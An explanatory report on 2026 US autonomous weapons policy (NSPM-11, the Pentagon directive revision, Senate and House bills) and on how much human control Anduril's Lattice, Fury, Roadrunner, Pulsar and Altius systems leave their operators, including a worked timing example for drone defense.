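The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, with a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A supplier that promises to follow the policy is therefore agreeing to rules that may change annually.

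The memorandum calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not repeat the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it criticizes America's competitors for having little regard for human oversight. It also orders a classified annex, so the public may not see all of the new rules.

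Another passage of the memorandum, which comes close to Brose's view of suppliers, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The first requirement clearly bars a supplier from keeping a remote off switch. It is less clear whether it also bars a published condition of sale, since a contract clause does not physically stop anyone from using a weapon.

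Observers disagreed about how much had changed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the memorandum as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that, despite the rhetoric, "there's a lot more continuity here than change". Both can be right, because the effect on weapons depends mostly on what the Pentagon puts in the new directive.

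Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried about what the Pentagon might remove in its haste. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers within two weeks. Several were about American interests more than the ethics of killing, so even someone with no moral objection to autonomous weapons has reason to want them answered. He asked how the Pentagon would stop autonomous weapons from hitting US troops, and whether adversaries might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces.

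The 90 days ran out on September 3. No report of a revised directive had appeared by early December.

Congress has been working on a law of its own. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense authorization bill that would write the directive's review process into statute. According to Liang, it would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add more concrete duties:

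- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack, with a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- The weapon must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- No AI may make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

None of this would require a person to approve each attack, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the first duty could be stricter than the current directive. Unless the final text made an exception, the missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can call back, would seem to fail the Senate's test. The jam-proof weapons that Luckey wants might also fail it if they keep attacking after they lose contact. The target records would help with accountability because investigators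 could see what the machine detected before it fired.

The House version asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues in updating its directive, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's bill the week before because they objected to the war in Iran, not to the provisions on autonomous weapons, which largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed measure on voter identification. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number, which suggests it had not yet become law.

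Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the start of its initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials in charge plan to consult Congress by the end of December about the powers the command needs. If Congress does not legislate, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

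## How much human control Anduril's systems leave

US policy permits weapons with very different amounts of human control, so Anduril's promise to follow it does not establish how much control a particular weapon leaves its operator. The amount also depends on whether one means what the weapon can do, how its owner has set it up, or how soldiers have used it. For example, a drone may be able to attack by itself but carry software that makes it wait for approval. Even if its owner has set it to attack without approval, it may have been used that way only in tests.

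### From sensor data to a weapon

In his interview with Douthat, Christian Brose described step by step how Lattice works. The software takes in radar data, camera images and intercepted signals, and combines them to pick out objects. It classifies each object, distinguishing a bird from a drone or an airplane from a missile. It then directs the sensors to track the object continuously. Finally, it can assign a weapon to defeat the object, "if that's the intent of the human operator". Brose called Lattice a fire-control system, the military's term for equipment that directs weapons onto targets, because "you are literally controlling acts of violence through software".

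In this account, the operator supplies the intent and the software does everything else. Brose did not explain how the operator expresses that intent. The operator might click on each object in turn, which would put a human in the loop, or might tell the system beforehand to shoot down whatever it classifies as an attack drone, and then watch.

The human control Brian Schimpf described varied by mission. In his example of drones surveying an airfield, a human would decide whether to engage each threat. For defense against drones, he told George that he wanted software to sort threats from non-threats, offer "intelligent suggestions" and "then have the system just automatically carry it out from there". Suggestions imply that somebody accepts them, so he probably meant that a soldier picks a plan and the machines execute it. Janes described Lattice working this way in a British trial, where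 it alerted operators and presented them with options. But a single plan could cover a dozen targets, and Schimpf thought the short timelines left "no choice" but to automate the response.

Anduril also uses the name Lattice for more than one product. One runs a network of sensors and weapons, and another, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, flies uncrewed aircraft, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

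### Fury

Fury, also called the YFQ-44A, is a robotic fighter jet for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which will send uncrewed jets into battle alongside crewed ones. Brose described it to Douthat as "fully autonomous, launching entirely without human control", and said it would fire weapons and conduct operations under human supervision.

On February 24, 2026, a Fury switched mission software in midair. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft flew itself to a chosen point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Lattice for Mission Autonomy and repeated the tasks before landing. The Air Force makes this possible by separating the software that keeps the aircraft safely in the air from the software that carries out the mission. Anduril's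 press release, which Joint Forces News published as *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), listed weapons integration among the next phases of testing, so this flight does not show who decides to shoot.

Anduril might not write the software that determines how Fury fights. The Air Force was not then considering Lattice for the program's first aircraft, and Edwards Air Force Base named Shield AI as the supplier of Fury's mission software. Anduril had developed the Lattice version with its own money.

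In July, a Fury fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only in software. According to Anduril's Mark Shushnar, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), Lattice took in a target track, "an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and the aircraft fired, so a human operator authorized the shot. Neither Shushnar nor the Air Force identified the operator, who could have been an airman, a civilian official or a contractor, since all three worked on the test team.

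The U.S. Air Force wrote in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, however, General Dale White said the tests had shown that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are consistent if the pilot chooses the target and the aircraft works out the approach and the moment of launch, but they conflict if the parameters can be an area of sky and a type of enemy aircraft, because then the aircraft chooses the target.

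Shushnar's account supports the first reading. As the Air Force has set it up, Fury has a human in the loop, and Directive 3000.09 would probably class it as semi-autonomous. The test is weaker evidence of how well the operator would judge targets in combat, because someone supplied the aircraft with a track of an imaginary target, and the operator did not have to judge whether it was an airliner.

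The announcement also did not explain what Fury does if the link fails. The Air Force said the operator maintains command and control "at all times", but nobody can guarantee that against an enemy who jams radios. If the link failed after the operator had chosen a target, a semi-autonomous Fury could still fire at that target but could not look for another. Brose's remedy, a crewed fighter flying close by, would make a lost link less likely but would not determine what Fury does if the link fails anyway.

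The rule will also become harder to apply if Fury attacks targets on the ground, because an operator who approves a strike on a truck has to consider who is standing near it. The July test did not involve that judgment. In September, Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, reported on images of the aircraft with air-to-ground weapons. A fit check shows only that a weapon fits, and the Air Force has long said that its first robotic wingmen will mainly fight other aircraft.

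### Mako's analysis and Brose's description

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, examined Lattice and Fury in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026). He wrote that Lattice breaks an operator's broad instructions into tasks for a team of aircraft, but that "the AI only proposes actions" and does not independently authorize or execute lethal force. In his view, this lets a commander confirm the target's identity and estimate civilian harm before approving an attack.

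That sounds more restrictive than Brose's fully autonomous jet firing weapons under supervision. Mako cited no source in the text for his claim about authorization. He also called the design "human-on-the-loop", although a system that can only propose an attack until someone authorizes it has a human in the loop. Brose knows the product much better, but he was speaking off the cuff to a general audience about an aircraft he wants to sell. He did not say whether the supervisors must approve each shot.

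The two accounts are compatible if Brose was describing what Fury can do and Mako was describing what its operators allow it to do. On what operators allow, the Air Force's statement is better evidence than either account, because the Air Force will own the aircraft and decide how to configure it. The statement supports Mako's conclusion about Fury but weakens his explanation, because he credited the design of Lattice, which the Air Force was not planning to use on its first aircraft. He made the same claim about Hivemind, again without a source. If an Air Force rule keeps a human in the loop, rather than a limit of the software, the Air Force can remove the human by changing the rule.

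Mako himself warned against assuming that these systems comply with the law. He mentioned automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily) and the difficulty of checking a company's secret algorithms under jamming.

### Counter-drone defenses

Anduril's air defenses are further along. The Army chose the company in October 2025 to supply fire control against drones, Ames reported in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (2025). In 2026, a joint military task force signed an $87 million contract to make Lattice its common command software for countering drones, according to Unmanned Airspace.

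Anduril's announcement, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), said the system "automates fire control" and lets one operator manage several threats at once. It also reported that Lattice made four kills in four attempts during a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground. That is encouraging but proves little, since a system that hit only half its targets would still have a one in sixteen chance of hitting four out of four. The kill count also doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones.

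"Automates fire control" might mean that software aims the weapon after a soldier decides to shoot, or that software makes that decision too. Columbus Free Press' *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, a critical article about a May 2026 exercise in Lithuania that connected more than 30 sensors and weapons, took the more alarming view. It attributed to Anduril the claim that Lattice works faster than "human decision loops". But Anduril had used that phrase in the November announcement to warn that enemy drone swarms can strike before human decision loops close. The article's concern is still reasonable, because Anduril also complained there that current systems cannot "execute kill-chain decisions at the speed required", and a company that offers to fix this presumably expects people to make fewer of those decisions.

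The public evidence therefore fits either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. The directive would class the first as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous. The second could still be exempt from senior review when defending a staffed base against incoming drones, but that exemption would be harder to claim for defending whole cities, which Brose also has in mind.

One weapon that Lattice can control is Roadrunner, a small twin-jet drone that takes off and lands vertically. The explosive version, Roadrunner-M, destroys itself along with its target. According to DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones* (2023), it can find a target, calculate an intercept path and engage using its own sensors and computer. Descriptions of its use, however, include a person. Palmer Luckey said it attacks "if you decide" that it should, and the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and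 Missiles* says it circles in a designated area and acts on an operator's command. That would put a human in the loop and make it semi-autonomous.

An operator can also launch Roadrunner at an unidentified object, keep studying the object while the drone flies toward it, and recall the drone if the object turns out to be harmless. With a conventional missile, the operator must decide before launch. This is probably what Anduril meant when it said that Roadrunner-M increases the operator's "engagement decision space", as Manufacturing Business Technology's *Anduril Debuts Twin-Jet Autonomous Aircraft for Combatting Aerial Threats* reported. The benefit shrinks if the operator has too many drones to watch, and Anduril says that one person can supervise several squadrons. Recalling a drone also requires a working communications link, and Anduril's launch announcement did not make clear whether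 a Roadrunner that loses contact returns or continues its attack.

Brose said in 2023 that the company was at "the very beginning" of giving these drones more autonomy, which it would need to fight large attacks without large crews. Roadrunner can also attack full-sized aircraft. If it ever selects targets by itself, the exemption for defenses against equipment would apply much more clearly to attacks on pilotless drones than to attacks on crewed jets.

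Pulsar, Anduril's jammer, probably leaves humans the least control. It uses AI to identify threats and disrupt them with electromagnetic energy, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Announces Pulsar Family of AI-Enabled EW Systems* (2024). Brose told Douthat that it had protected American bases and aircraft in the war with Iran, and that defenders should try jamming before shooting. He said air defense has to identify and defeat threats within seconds, too fast for a person to keep up. That suggests a human on the loop at most, though neither he nor the 2024 announcement specified who approves the jamming. Because it only jams equipment, Pulsar could avoid senior review even with a human out of the loop. Losing a radio link also matters less for a jammer on a base, because it does not have to fly out of its operator's reach.

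### Sixty seconds

An example with invented numbers shows why defenders want to automate. If radar detects a drone 3 kilometers from a base, flying toward it at 50 meters a second, the drone will arrive in 60 seconds. In that time, one operator could look at the camera image, check whether any friendly drones are due back and approve the shot.

If ten drones arrive together and the operator handles them one at a time, each gets 6 seconds. That is too long, because the operator would approve the tenth shot just as the drone hit the base. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, the operator has to make all ten decisions in the first 40 seconds, which leaves 4 seconds each. An operator who took 10 seconds per drone could approve shots at only four in time, and the other six would get through.

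Jamming helps, but its range also limits the operator's time. Army Recognition gives Pulsar an effective range of 2 kilometers against the smallest class of drones. At 50 meters a second, the attackers would come within range 40 seconds before impact. If the interceptors need 20 of those seconds, the operator has 20 seconds to see which drones the jamming has stopped and approve shots at the rest.

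The operator could instead approve all ten as a group, with most of a minute to make that one decision. The system would still count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, but the operator would have to notice if the third object was a friendly drone flying home. Alternatively, the operator could switch the defenses to automatic and watch for mistakes, as the crew of a Phalanx gun does. Better radar would leave more time to judge each drone individually. Detecting the drones at 10 kilometers instead of 3 would give the operator 200 seconds before impact, or 18 seconds per drone after allowing for the interceptors' flight.

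Requiring someone to approve each shot at drones diving on a base would therefore either get soldiers killed or lead people to approve shots by reflex. The example does not similarly support automating attacks, because a parked missile launcher is not flying toward the operator, and a drone overhead can often circle while somebody takes a second look.

### Altius

Altius, Anduril's family of small drones, includes armed versions that do that. The best public evidence on who approves their strikes is still the account Trae Stephens gave Swisher in 2023, in which a human is in the loop. Anduril's later clarification did not retract what he said about this drone, so the directive would probably class Altius as semi-autonomous.

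The directive governs the American military, however, and Ukraine's military has used Altius in combat. Stephens spoke before most of that use and was describing how the drone was meant to work. No public evidence shows an Altius choosing its own target in Ukraine, and Brose's impression was that skilled pilots were flying most drones there into their targets. Neither man explained what an Altius does when jamming cuts off the operator's picture. This must happen often in Ukraine, and Schimpf has given jamming as one reason to move away from manually piloted drones. As with Fury, an Altius could pursue a tank that the operator had already selected and remain semi-autonomous, but if it searched for a different tank, the human would be out of the loop.

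### Failures and predictability

Douthat raised three reported failures with Brose: that Ukraine had stopped using some of Anduril's drones after they failed in battle, that a counter-drone test in Oregon had started a 22-acre wildfire, and that a Fury prototype had had an engine-related failure. Douthat did not name the drones used in Ukraine, which were probably Altius.

Brose said the engine fire "just didn't happen" and that the company had corrected a reporter who had received wrong information. But Douthat had asked about an engine-related failure, which might not have involved a fire. Brose did not address the wildfire. On Ukraine, he said that Anduril's systems were still operating there and that no company had sent anything that worked perfectly out of the box. His account and Douthat's can both be true if Ukraine dropped one model and kept others.

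He also replied more broadly that Anduril fails "every single day" on purpose. It has spent its own money on about 330,000 acres of test ranges, where engineers break the systems to find their limits. This is a good answer to criticism of failed tests, but it is less reassuring about Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones. None of the three reports describes a weapon attacking the wrong target, so they are evidence about reliability more than about human control.

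Reliability still matters for control, because a supervisor can only correct a machine if they know how it normally behaves. If a robotic aircraft on its way to an airfield suddenly turns toward a village, it may be avoiding a radar, or it may have mistaken a bus for a launcher. An operator who has seen it avoid radars many times can tell the difference and step in. But if the aircraft has often turned for no apparent reason, the operator can't tell, and will either interrupt constantly or stop paying attention.

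Brose told Douthat that operators are "just not going to use" systems that are not predictable and reliable. They would probably refuse in training, when they can send the machine back, but soldiers under attack may use whatever they have.

Frequent updates make the problem harder. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, praised the separation of flight and mission software because it lets engineers change the aircraft very quickly. "You're going to keep getting better and better," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But an update that improves the software's decisions on average can also change behavior that an operator has learned to expect. In February, Hivemind and Lattice completed the same test points in the same aircraft, but a pilot supervising that aircraft in combat would also need to know whether the two systems make the same mistakes.
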